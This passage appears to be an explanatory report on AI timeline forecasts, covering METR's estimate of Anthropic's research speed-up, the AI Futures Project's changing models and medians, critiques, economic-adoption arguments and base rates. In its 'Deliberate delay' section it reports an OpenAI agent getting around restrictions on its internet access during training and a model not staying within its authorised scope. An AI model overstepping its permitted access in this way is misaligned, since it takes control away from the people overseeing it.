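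Some forecasts depend on only one company's progress. For example, an Automated Coder counts as having arrived once the first leading company has one, even if its competitors don't. But anyone forecasting progress across the whole industry shouldn't assume that every developer is moving at Anthropic's pace.

### Faster at what?

METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and METR was also unsure how far the acceleration extends to broader and vaguer work. Anthropic says Claude can match or outperform skilled people at running a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain when it has to use judgement in choosing goals. Summarising METR's findings, McCandlish likewise says that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

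Even if the faster progress applies only to checkable tasks, it could bring other abilities sooner, because Anthropic can use models that are good at experiments to work on the remaining weaknesses. Whether they help depends on how much of that work is running experiments and how much is deciding which ones to run.

### How strong would the loop have to be?

Naam has argued that the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to produce an intelligence explosion. METR's assessment makes a shortfall that large less likely but doesn't rule it out.

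Cunningham and colleagues estimate that research productivity rises 9% for each point on the capabilities index, where 15% is needed. By that estimate, the feedback loop from AI to AI research would have to become about 1.7 times as strong, or nearly four times as strong if research labour counts for only half of research effort.

The loop would be five to ten times too weak on the same measure if each point added only 1.5% to 3% to research productivity. Over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, AI would then have made research 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive. Overall progress would be 1.1 to 1.25 times as fast, using the same growth rates as in the table of code figures.

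Those values are well below METR's central estimate but close to its low case, in which the pace has risen by 1.3x and AI accounts for 80% of the increase. Naam's claim can therefore be right if the slow comparison period explains most of the apparent doubling, but not if the pace really doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase. Tadepalli attributes a smaller share to AI, which puts the result in between.

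The newest models may also have strengthened the feedback loop since Claude Opus 4.8. METR's main result can't show whether they did, because it only compares the average pace before October 2025 with the average after it. The pace could have jumped once and then held steady, or it could still have been rising in October 2026. A milestone that was four years away at the old pace could be two years away if the new pace is steady, but fifteen months away if it keeps rising.

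## How the AI Futures forecasts combine these parts

The AI Futures Project combines time horizons, growth in computing power and the speed-up from AI research in a single calculation. It publishes its models, the guesses behind them and many of its mistakes, so its forecasts are the easiest short-timeline forecasts to examine. They have changed a lot since *AI 2027* came out in April 2025.

*AI 2027* is a month-by-month story in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. Most of its authors expected slower progress. Scott Alexander, who helped write it, suggested in *Introducing AI 2027* that readers treat it as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that progress had roughly a 20% chance of being at least that fast. He and others on the team had median forecasts in the later 2020s or early 2030s.

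### Two ways to date a Superhuman Coder

The forecast behind the story was for a milestone called the Superhuman Coder. A company reaches it when it can use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has research engineers, with each agent working 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. This is harder to reach than the Automated Coder, which only has to get as much done as the human engineers would without AI.

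The simpler of the project's two methods extended METR's time-horizon trend to the task length a Superhuman Coder would need, and allowed for AI speeding up research along the way. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model Dec 2025 Update* (2025) reports that, with Lifland's median settings, this method gives January 2027 if each doubling takes less time than the last and September 2028 if every doubling takes equally long.

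The other method tried to account for the difference between benchmarks and real work. It started from the date when AI would saturate RE-Bench, a METR set of machine-learning research problems, by scoring too high for the benchmark to distinguish better models. The forecasters then listed the gaps between such an AI and a Superhuman Coder. For instance, the AI might still struggle with very large programs or with work that can't be scored automatically, or it might be too slow and expensive. They guessed how long human researchers would need to close each gap, added up the times, and shortened the total because AI would speed up the research. If AI saturated the benchmark in mid-2026 and the gaps added up to three years of human work, research at twice the normal pace would close them by the end of 2027.

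Most of those times are guesses. Adding them also assumes that researchers close the gaps one after another. If different teams worked on all the gaps at once, the total time would be only as long as the longest gap takes to close.

### titotal's critique of the curve

In June 2025 the writer titotal published a long critique of the forecast. It mainly criticized the faster-than-exponential curve, for which titotal found little support in theory or data. With this curve, the result hardly depends on how good AI is today. If the next doubling of task length takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last, even an AI limited to one-second tasks would be able to do tasks that take a working year in about three years.

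titotal also argued that the curve fitted the past badly. If a doubling took four months in early 2025 and each one was 10% shorter than the one before, doublings in 2019 would have taken about a year. METR's data up to early 2025 show little sign of such a long acceleration.

The authors kept the curve, on the grounds that AI able to beat people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. A comment on the AI Futures Project's blog gives a simple picture of how that could happen. Suppose the quality of a person's work rises in a straight line with the time available, and so does the quality of AI's work. AI starts higher, because it can produce something decent at once, but gains less from each extra hour. The lines cross at:

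horizon = (AI's head start) / (people's gain per hour − AI's gain per hour)

With a head start of ten points and a difference of one point per hour, the horizon is ten hours. If developers reduce that difference by a quarter of a point each year, the horizon grows to about 13 hours, then 20, then 40, and becomes infinite in the fourth year. Steady progress would therefore produce an explosive curve. But according to the comment, nobody has an objective scale for the quality of work, so it isn't clear that a straight line in these units means anything.

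This makes faster-than-exponential growth plausible at some stage, but doesn't show when it begins. Late in 2025, Kokotajlo calculated that replacing his faster-than-exponential curve with an ordinary exponential would delay the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034. If horizons kept doubling every four months, as they had recently, even an exponential would put it in 2030.

On the gaps, a reply to titotal noted that the forecast tried to account for the difference between tidy, automatically scored tasks and other tasks, but conceded that the adjustment might be too small.

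### Newman's four conditions

The software engineer Steve Newman was less concerned with the curve than with what would have to happen in the world. In *When Decades Become Days* he named four conditions for superintelligence to arrive as soon as *AI 2027* describes:

- AI has to speed up its own development enormously. By the end of the scenario, research goes 2,500 times as fast as it would without AI, or nearly seven years of progress a day. Newman worked out one way to get there: AI would have to choose experiments 10 times better, learn 5 times as much from each, avoid bugs that would have ruined half of them, and get by with a twenty-fifth of the computing power.
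- AI has to become good at messy work as well as tidy problems. Lifland's answer was that large coding projects also require judgement, such as noticing that an approach is failing, and that AI would carry this judgement over to other jobs.
- Nearly all of it has to happen inside the laboratory, because there is no time to learn from use. Newman's counterexample was Waymo, whose self-driving cars began honking at one another at night in a San Francisco car park, a problem the developers discovered only once many cars were in service.
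- People have to get the process going with little help from AI. The scenario has the Superhuman Coder making progress five times as fast, but engineers spend much of their time on things other than writing code, and progress also needs chips and data.

Newman added that surprises delay complicated plans more often than they speed them up, so a plan in which nothing goes wrong is usually too optimistic.

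The evidence from 2026 bears mostly on his last condition. If METR is right about Anthropic, AI already speeds up progress considerably, even though no one has an Automated Coder yet, so people don't have to start the loop without AI's help. There is much less evidence that judgement learned in programming carries over to other jobs, or that AI can master those jobs without practising them.

### The AI Futures Model

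In December 2025 the project replaced its old methods with the AI Futures Model, a computer simulation of a leading AI company. Its inputs include forecasts of the company's computing power and staff, METR's horizons, and estimates of how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Only some of these values come from data, and the authors call the rest intuitive guesses. The simulation repeats a cycle:

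1. It uses the company's effective compute to estimate how good its AI is at coding and how good its research taste is.
2. Better coding gets experiments running sooner, and better taste gets more out of each one. The supply of chips limits how much either can help.
3. This research makes the software more efficient, though each further gain takes more effort.
4. More efficient software and larger training runs raise effective compute, and the cycle starts again.

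An Automated Coder arrives when effective compute reaches a level that AI Futures originally set by extending the horizon trend. The Superhuman AI Researcher arrives when AI's research taste also matches the best human researcher's. After that, the model simulates AI improving itself. Running the simulation many times with different values for the uncertain inputs gives a range of dates for each milestone.

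With Lifland's median settings, the new model put the Superhuman Coder in December 2031, five years later than the old horizon method. Very little of the change came from new evidence about AI. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model Dec 2025 Update* divides the delay roughly as follows:

| Change to the model | Delay |
|---|---|
| AI helps research less before it can do all the coding | 2 years |
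| New estimates, mostly about time horizons | 1 year |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Experiments need computing power as well as people | 1 year |

The largest item includes a mistake in the old model, which assumed that if AI made research permanently twice as fast, software would improve twice as fast forever. In fact, faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. The old model also had a bug that exaggerated how much AI would help on the way to the Superhuman Coder. The authors therefore conceded a good deal about how the forecast worked, but kept the curve that titotal had attacked.

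An intelligence explosion is also less likely in the new model. In its median case, improvements in research taste alone can't sustain one, because each doubling of AI's contribution to research takes 20% longer than the last, whereas in the old model each took about 30% less time. Doublings get faster in 38% of the new model's simulations.

Lifland and Kokotajlo both chose later dates than the model's. Lifland moved the median for the Automated Coder milestone from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown errors and data shortages. Kokotajlo added a year to the model's date of 2029, although he felt intuitively that the milestone could not be more than five years away.

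### Coding uplift as a better yardstick

The model still depended on a guess about which time horizon an Automated Coder needs, and Kokotajlo's guess was not firm. According to the AI Futures Project, he cut it in April 2026 from three years to one, measured at 80% reliability, because a single model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him.

In August the project added two other ways of setting the requirement, one based on the revenue of the leading AI company and one on coding uplift, meaning how many times faster AI makes the company's software engineers. The authors gave most weight to uplift. An uplift of 1x means no help at all, so they extend the growth of uplift minus one:

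months to wait = doubling time × log2((uplift needed − 1) / (uplift today − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2x, that uplift minus one doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to 20x. The wait is then 5 × log2(19), or about 21 months, which gives May 2028. Other starting values give other dates:

| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling every 3.5 months | Doubling every 5 months |
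|---|---|---|
| 1.2x | July 2028 | May 2029 |
| 2x | November 2027 | May 2028 |
| 4x | May 2027 | September 2027 |

The 1.2x uplift estimate comes from METR's follow-up trial, which probably understated the effect, and the 4x estimate comes from a survey of Anthropic's staff, who probably overstated it. The dates span two years, much less than the range that different horizon curves allow. This narrower range is an improvement, but it depends on someone measuring uplift properly.

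*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reports that Kokotajlo was struck by how closely the horizon, uplift and revenue methods agreed on a date. He took this as a reason to be somewhat more confident. But he had chosen the inputs to all three himself, and the authors admit that they may have unconsciously favoured values that confirmed their views.

### Each author's medians

The table groups the forecasts by milestone because comparing dates for different milestones wouldn't show how views have changed. Brendan Halstead published his first forecast in August 2026.

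| Milestone | Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion | April 2025 | 2028 | – | – |
| Superhuman Coder | April 2025 | – | 2030 | – |
| Automated Coder | December 2025 | 2030 | mid-2032 | – |
| Automated Coder | January 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 | – |
| Automated Coder | April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | – |
| Automated Coder | August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |
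| Superhuman AI Researcher | December 2025 | 2031 | – | – |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | August 2026 | end of 2028 | about 2030 | – |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | November 2026 | 2027 | 2027 | 2027 |

A Superhuman AI Researcher is by definition an Automated Coder, so the authors' medians for the Automated Coder must now also be 2027 or earlier.

### How *AI 2027* has done so far

The scenario made many dated predictions that could later be graded. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as they had predicted. By July 2026, further data had raised the estimate to about 75%, and in August they gave a range of 70% to 90%, depending on the measures and the method of averaging.

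The individual results vary widely:

- The scenario had the best score on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%.
- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion predicted.
- OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months late.
- METR's 80% horizon grew about as fast as the original forecasting model implied (1.04x), but at only 0.66x the pace of the curve on the scenario's well-known graph. The authors acknowledge that this graph contained an error.
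- AI's contribution to research was well behind. The authors' estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as their original estimate for the start of the scenario.

In November the same authors wrote that AI's contribution to the pace of progress was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In that scenario, AI speeds up progress by 1.7x in about April 2027, and they think Anthropic reached that speedup in November 2026. This is consistent with the grade, which averages many measures, because the five months refer to only one. The length of task that AI can complete is still far behind the graph, as Naam has stressed.

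Oddly, though, one of the scenario's weakest predictions became its strongest within months. AI's contribution may have grown very quickly in 2026. But the authors also switched from their own estimates of uplift to METR's assessment of one company, which may explain part of the jump.

### The update of November 2026

Lifland and colleagues interpret METR's estimates for Anthropic as an AI-attributable acceleration of 1.7x, which matches 80% of one doubling (2^0.8 ≈ 1.7). This is a much larger effect than making staff 1.7 times as productive, which would speed up overall progress by only about 1.1x according to Greenblatt's equation.

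Their own model had not expected it. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive of the three, had given under 4% to an acceleration of at least 1.7x by November 2026. They looked for the cause in the model's settings and structure and reached no firm conclusion. In the meantime they dated the Superhuman AI Researcher in several ways:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
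| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7x acceleration in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growth in how much each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index adds to research uplift | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model, if a software-only intelligence explosion occurs | sometime in 2027 |
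| Extending the share of Anthropic's research that AI automates | late 2027 |
| Extending the uplift that staff report | mid-2028 |

The February date is the earliest partly because the model, unlike most of the other methods, includes further acceleration as AI takes over more of the research. The date moves later if the surviving simulations must also have an acceleration of 1.2x in May 2026, since that rules out many of the simulations with the fastest growth.

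These results support the authors' forecasts that a Superhuman AI Researcher is likely in 2027 and that Top-Expert-Dominating AI has a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much. The authors urge the whole industry to pause, and if it does, that assumption won't hold.

The agreement among the methods is weaker evidence than it appears in the table, because most of them use METR's estimate, Anthropic's own ratings or the opinions of Anthropic's staff. If Anthropic's progress in 2026 was slower than these sources indicate, most of the dates are too early for the same reason.

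The 4% also cuts both ways. A surprising report may show that the model was wrong, or it may itself be mistaken. Suppose a reader accepts the 4%, and thinks METR would have reported such a figure 80% of the time if the acceleration really was 1.7x or more, and 10% of the time if it was smaller. The chance that it really is that large is then:

(0.04 × 0.8) / (0.04 × 0.8 + 0.96 × 0.1) = 25%

Someone who never trusted the model's 4% can reasonably reach a much higher estimate. But keeping only the simulations that match METR's figure assumes the figure is right, and it relies on a small, unusual subset of simulations from a model that has just failed a test.

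### Who disagrees with the update

Zvi agrees that forecasts should have moved earlier. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also thinks many people are overreacting to METR after ignoring months of similar statements from Anthropic and OpenAI, and that some now treat superintelligence in 2027 as expected rather than merely possible.

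Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, is more sceptical. He largely endorses METR's findings but argues that they concern the automation of AI research and are not evidence about the next step, from a Superhuman AI Researcher to AI that beats experts at nearly everything. That step may require data from fields outside AI, which faster AI research can't provide. This is a strong objection to the 35–65% figure. AI Futures itself describes its model's conversion of research ability into general ability as "very rough", and Newman had raised the same doubt about learning in the laboratory.

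Tadepalli also tested the high uplift that some analysts, including himself, had used to explain Anthropic's acceleration. He calculates that if AI made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best models. OpenAI asked its own staff a similar question. The median researcher would have given up 40% of the team's headcount to use current AI instead of GPT-5.2, which Tadepalli converts into an uplift of about 1.3x. The two figures aren't quite comparable, since GPT-5.2 already helped and the staff worked for a different company, but those differences don't easily explain a gap as wide as 1.3x to 7x.

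His other evidence is that Google DeepMind has largely caught up with its rivals' public models, although its research automation looks more like OpenAI's than Anthropic's. If AI's help with research already determined who was ahead, a company with weaker internal models should have fallen further behind.

All of them are arguing about evidence that Anthropic mostly redacted. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who complains that METR's report "is missing too much". Cotra, who finds the evidence alarming, also wants far more of it made public.

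### What the moving medians mean

Lifland's median for a coding milestone was 2030 in April 2025, mid-2032 in December, and January 2030 the following August. His median for the Superhuman AI Researcher then moved from about 2030 to 2027 within three months. Revisions in both directions are a better sign than a date that only ever moves later, because they suggest that he isn't simply defending a conclusion. But their size shows that any of these medians could easily be wrong by two or three years.

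The dates also changed for different reasons. In December 2025, corrections to the model changed the date more than new evidence did. In April 2026, the main causes were faster growth in METR's horizons and Kokotajlo's lower requirement. The November change came mostly from a single report. A reader who doubts METR's estimate has good reason to stay closer to the August dates, but the December corrections apply regardless of the reader's view of Anthropic.

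A median can also move by years when the probabilities have changed only a little. Lifland's August forecast for the Automated Coder had an 80% interval from June 2027 to October 2070. He put 40% of the probability between his median, January 2030, and the end of that interval, so moving a few percentage points across the median can shift it a long way. His median moved by two and a half years between December and August, but his 10th percentile was mid-2027 in both forecasts. For someone deciding how to prepare, the chance of arrival by a fixed date, such as the end of 2030, is a steadier guide.

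## From capable systems to a transformed economy

The AI Futures forecasts are about AI that a single company could own. A Superhuman AI Researcher could be running in 2027 without any hospital, law firm or steel mill changing how it operates. A forecast of transformative AI in the full sense also has to account for the time the rest of the economy takes to adopt the technology.

In 2025, Ege Erdil's median forecast for the full automation of remote work was around 2045. His median for US economic growth above 5% a year was later, at 2055 to 2060, according to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*.

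*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three dates: when a capability first exists, when people use it in ordinary products, and when it measurably affects productivity, jobs or national security.

Several steps lie between a capable system and a changed economy:

| Step | What has to happen | An example of the delay |
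|---|---|---|
| Products | Developers make a model reliable enough for a particular job | Self-driving cars needed over two decades of cautious testing |
| Adoption | People and firms choose to use the product | In August 2024, 40% of US adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours |
| Reorganised work | Firms change jobs, training and buildings to suit the technology | Electricity did little for factory productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station |
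| Physical investment | Firms build data centres, chip factories and robots | A chip factory takes about three years to build |
| Regulation | Governments approve uses and settle who is liable | The US Food and Drug Administration supervises AI in medical devices |

### The argument from past technologies

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the best-known case for a slow transformation in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They call electricity "normal" too, so they don't mean that AI will have little effect. They mean that its effects will take decades. Their argument has four premises:

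1. Better models change the economy only once developers have built them into products and people use those products.
2. Where mistakes are costly, products improve slowly, because developers can't let them fail freely in the real world. Much of the necessary knowledge is also unwritten, and differs from one organisation to the next.
3. Firms, habits and laws change at the speed of people, however quickly the software improves.
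4. Work that machines take over becomes cheap, and people move to work that machines can't yet do. No single moment therefore arrives at which most of the economy becomes automatic.

They conclude that the economic effects will be gradual even if AI research speeds up without limit.

Their example for the second premise is a sepsis-prediction tool that the medical-records company Epic sold to hospitals. The tool did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its test results partly reflected diagnoses that doctors had already made. Cotra and Narayanan, in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, discuss two further delays of this kind: developers have to wait for real-world failures to learn from, and people may not want new systems tested on them.

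The third premise has the best historical support. Factory owners gained little from swapping steam engines for electric motors until they redesigned whole buildings around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and supervised workers.

The figures on working hours show why this kind of redesign matters for AI too. The study behind them estimated that generative AI had raised US labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. That is a quarter of the share of working hours in which people used it, which implies that AI made each of those hours about 25% more productive. If people used equally good AI in every working hour, productivity would rise by about 25% once and then stop rising. An economic transformation requires AI that does whole jobs, or firms that redesign jobs around AI.

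But the argument depends heavily on AI being like earlier technologies. AI good enough to replace a consultant could help plan the reorganisation it requires, which electric motors could not do for factories. Sarma and colleagues warn decision-makers not to assume that the historical gaps will hold.

### Erdil's revenue curve

In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) argues for extrapolating revenue to estimate when AI will automate remote work, because no benchmark measures how much of that work it can do. His argument doesn't rely on slow adoption as such.

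Jobs that people can do from home pay about $7.4 trillion a year in the United States. Multiplying this by four to estimate the world total gives about $30 trillion, which Erdil cuts to $20 trillion because other countries have fewer such jobs. He takes this as the revenue AI would earn if it did all remote work. On the trend as of April 2025, when he wrote, Nvidia's revenue would reach that level in seven or eight years.

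He then argues that growth will slow, as it usually does. Internet companies' revenue doubled about every year in the 1990s but has doubled at most twice since, after inflation. For AI, he expects the growth rate to fall by about 30% with each doubling of revenue, so each doubling would take about 43% longer than the last. If the first takes a year, seven doublings would take 26 years, compared with seven years at a constant growth rate.

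He doesn't expect AI to sustain the trend, for two further reasons. First, he thinks research needs more chips and real-world data as well as more thought, so he gives a software-only speed-up only about a 10% chance over the next decade. Second, he expects AI's cost advantage to shrink as it takes on harder work. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, about a thousand times faster at translation, and less than ten times faster at the online research that OpenAI's Deep Research does. If the advantage does shrink this way, automating all remote work would take about as much computation as the brains now doing it.

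Overall, he puts the chance of full automation of remote work within ten years at about 30%, so he takes the possibility seriously. In 2023, his median estimate was 40 years.

The slowdown hasn't happened so far. Fortune reported in August 2026 that Nvidia's quarterly revenue had reached $96.2 billion, up 106% in a year. Erdil had noted that Nvidia's annualised revenue was rising by about $20 billion each quarter, and over the latest year it rose by about $50 billion a quarter. It is now $385 billion, and at the latest growth rate it would take another 5.5 years to reach his threshold. That would be in early 2032, slightly sooner than in his original extrapolation.

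AI companies' own revenue is growing faster. Reuters reported that Anthropic's passed $65 billion a year by the end of July 2026, and reports of OpenAI's in August and September ranged from $40 billion to $70 billion, with the higher figure coming from unnamed sources. If the two together earn $120 billion a year, their revenue would reach $20 trillion in early 2031 if it grew 3.2x a year, as leading AI companies' did in 2024, or around the start of 2030 at the 4.7x of 2025. Sustaining either rate would be extraordinary, since $20 trillion is nearly a fifth of world output. Anthropic's growth also explains much of the recent rate. Todd found that Anthropic had been growing about 10x a year and OpenAI 3–4x, so their combined growth sped up as Anthropic's share of revenue rose. It may slow again once Anthropic has no more customers to win from OpenAI.

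The threshold is the weakest part of Erdil's method. Todd gives the example of coding tasks that AI does for $0.30 and a person would do for $30. If AI did all remote work at 1% of the wage, AI companies would earn $200 billion from it rather than $20 trillion. Their revenue is already close to $200 billion, yet people still do most remote work. Revenue is good evidence that customers find AI useful, but it can't be used to predict when their jobs will be automated without also knowing how much AI companies will charge.

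### If AI research comes first

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that AI need not spread through the economy sector by sector before it becomes very powerful, because only three adopters matter much at first: AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies are lightly regulated and already use their newest models immediately. If those models automate AI research, they could produce superintelligence, which would then help remove obstacles to adoption elsewhere, for instance by getting officials to cut red tape.

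They also think Narayanan and Kapoor focus on the most cautious users, when the boldest ones determine how quickly AI is adopted. Hospitals may never have got a good sepsis predictor, but one study found that 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their hospital to buy anything. Another found that the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. But these figures count a doctor who checks one treatment plan a month the same as one who checks them all, and the survey of US adults showed that many people can use AI without using it for many hours.

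Their answer to the slow progress of self-driving cars is that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the two decades of work reflect how much data AI needs rather than a limit set by the world. This is a good reply if AI comes to learn as efficiently as people do, but Dwarkesh Patel thinks that is one of the abilities it lacks.

In May 2023, a researcher at Epoch AI put the chance of transformative AI within four years at about 1%. He counted AI as transformative if world output or energy use rose 30% above its previous peak within a year, or if fewer than a billion people remained alive. He estimated that even if software as efficient as the human brain already existed, all the AI chips in the world could run only about 10 million AI workers, compared with a human workforce of around 3 billion.

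One reader accepted the calculation but argued that it didn't matter, because if transformative AI came within four years, he expected little of the economy to be automated before "the point of no return". He thought the 10 million AI workers would all do AI research, where each improvement makes the next generation better, instead of working in shops and offices. Another reader guessed that the world had fewer than 100,000 machine-learning researchers, so 10 million would multiply the field a hundredfold.

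The researcher replied that he thought it somewhat likely that AI close to AGI would be trained within four years, but he expected a long wait afterwards. He allowed three to nine months for the main training run, six to twelve months for fine-tuning and safety tests, and one to three years for deployment. By his estimates, explosive growth would follow between 21 months and almost five years after the start of training. For such growth to occur by the end of 2030, the training run would have to begin between spring 2026 and spring 2029.

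The shortage of chips has eased since then. In spring 2026 Todd estimated that the world's computing power could do the work of about 100 million people at GPT-5's level of ability. At a growth rate of 2.5x a year, it would match a workforce of 3 billion around the end of 2029, although more capable AI may need more computation for each AI worker.

Factories and robots are harder to fit into a forecast of a transformed economy by late 2030. If a Superhuman AI Researcher arrived at the end of 2027, a chip factory begun the next day would open only at the end of the four-year forecast period. AI can shorten the planning, but if building, testing and getting permission take up half of a six-year transition, the transition would still last three years even if the rest were instantaneous. AI Futures concedes that industry has higher barriers than office work, but doesn't consider them insurmountable.

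Even so, what the fast view predicts may meet Open Philanthropy's definition of transformative AI, which also counts a change that has become unavoidable, even if it has not yet happened. A superintelligence in one company's data centre in 2029 might qualify before the factories are built.

### What would change their minds?

In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 joint article in Asterisk, the *AI 2027* team said they expect AI to transform the world radically within a decade, with progress speeding up sharply once it automates AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, expect the gradual yearly growth that other technologies have brought.

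Most economic data can't show in advance which view is right. If AI research is automated first, hardly any jobs need to disappear before then, so slow adoption in 2026 is consistent with both views. Evidence from inside the AI companies is more useful. Sarma and colleagues name two signs that would undermine the assumptions behind longer timelines: AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own, or automating over half of AI research. Anthropic's figure for the share of research that Claude leads is 26%, still well short of half, and Claude leads that work under supervision, which is less than automating it.

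Erdil might change his mind if AI automated over half of AI research, which he thinks is about as hard to automate as remote work in general. He also wrote that he would be surprised if the AI industry's revenue kept at least doubling every year for eight years.

It would be less persuasive to Narayanan and Kapoor, who hold that fast progress in AI methods does not change the economic timetable. For the same reason, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* says that disappointment with GPT-5 was a poor reason to agree with them. To change their minds, they would need to see AI move quickly from the laboratory into work that nobody had adapted for it. A commenter in *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?* reports that Narayanan would change his assessment significantly if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. The best model scored 3% on AA-Briefcase's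 office projects, which suggests that no such assistant existed when the test was run.

The fast view would look much less plausible if AI took over most AI research and progress didn't speed up, or if progress did speed up but the resulting systems made little headway in other fields for years. AI Futures gave a window of two to ten years for self-improvement to begin, so its absence in 2027 wouldn't refute the forecast.

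### Adoption, profits and jobs in 2026

The share of US firms that tell the Census Bureau they use AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (August 2026). If that growth continues, the share would reach about 48% at the end of 2030 on a straight line, or about 59% on an S-shaped curve. The survey counts any firm that uses AI, however little, so even 59% could occur in a fairly ordinary economy.

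Large firms are adopting AI agents faster, but with limited benefit so far. McKinsey found in *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. Firms may be paying now for gains that will come after they reorganise, as the factory owners did, or the agents may not be much use.

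In software, too, gains shrink from one step to the next. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found, as MIT Sloan reported in September 2026, that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads didn't rise to match. Programmers were among the first to adopt AI and had the fewest physical obstacles, so output in other industries probably won't follow AI's abilities closely either.

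The clearest sign of change in the labour market is among people starting their careers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, but found no widespread displacement of workers. A firm can stop hiring juniors without redesigning anything, so one would expect an early effect there, and this effect is little evidence of how soon AI could replace experienced staff.

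None of these figures suggests that ordinary diffusion will transform the economy within four years. Revenue does suggest rapid adoption, but it mostly measures what customers will pay to try AI and to use it alongside their staff. A forecast of a transformed economy by late 2030 therefore depends on the AI-research route working, and working early enough for the economy to change by then.

### Deliberate delay

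Besides adopting AI slowly, people can deliberately slow its development. OpenAI and Anthropic did so briefly in 2026. OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in August and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, an OpenAI agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training, and the company paused training and other tool-using work with its most capable models. It then shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which Reuters reported had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. By November, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra.

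Pauses this short hardly affect a four-year forecast. A pause delays a milestone by at most its own length, and by less if other companies keep working or chips accumulate in the meantime. A one-year halt across the industry would delay a Superhuman AI Researcher from late 2027 to late 2028, still within the four-year window, but would push anything due in 2030 outside it.

Some of the industry's leaders now say they want a slower pace. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei proposed outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination between companies on how fast to go, and international cooperation. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed. But Anthropic committed on its own only to the evaluators, a step Altman promised to match, and evaluators don't in themselves slow development. Companies have a strong reason to wait for one another before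 doing more. In February, Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate, saying it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors.

Governments could impose a slowdown that companies won't choose, but the US government has shown little interest in doing so. President Trump said in late September that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes". That week he signed a voluntary accord with six technology companies that covers internal controls and outside auditors. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't needed, although Meta had delayed one of its models over safety concerns. The United States and China have agreed to hold talks on AI, which an international limit would require, but they have not agreed on a limit.

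A serious accident or a wave of job losses could quickly change the politics of AI. Any new rules might not affect the part of AI development that matters most to forecasts of transformative AI within about four years, because rules on selling AI to hospitals or banks would still let a company use its models in its own research.

Most forecasts of short timelines leave out deliberate delay, as the AI Futures Project now openly does in its own. Including it can make the forecast date much later. The Epoch AI researcher who ruled out transformative AI within four years thought it would probably arrive within 15 years if nothing delayed it. Once he allowed for regulation, other delays and errors in his model, his median was about 20 years.

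## Base rates, expert surveys and the record of past forecasts

A forecaster can also set trends aside and start from the fact that people have tried to build a thinking machine for 70 years without succeeding. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for turning such a record into a probability. Someone who knows only that the sun has risen every day so far can use the rule to estimate the chance that it will rise tomorrow.

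The rule treats every possible yearly chance of success, from 0% to 100%, as equally likely at the start. Each failure then makes the high values less believable. After n years of failure, the chance of at least one success in the next k years is:

k / (n + k + 1)

AI became a research field in 1956, so n is 70, and the chance for the next four years is 4/75, or about 5%.

The rule is weakest in its starting assumption, which would have given AI a 50% chance of success in its first year, 1956, when n was zero. If the chance for that year was instead 1 in 100, the same method gives only about 2% for the four years from now.

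### Counting effort instead of years

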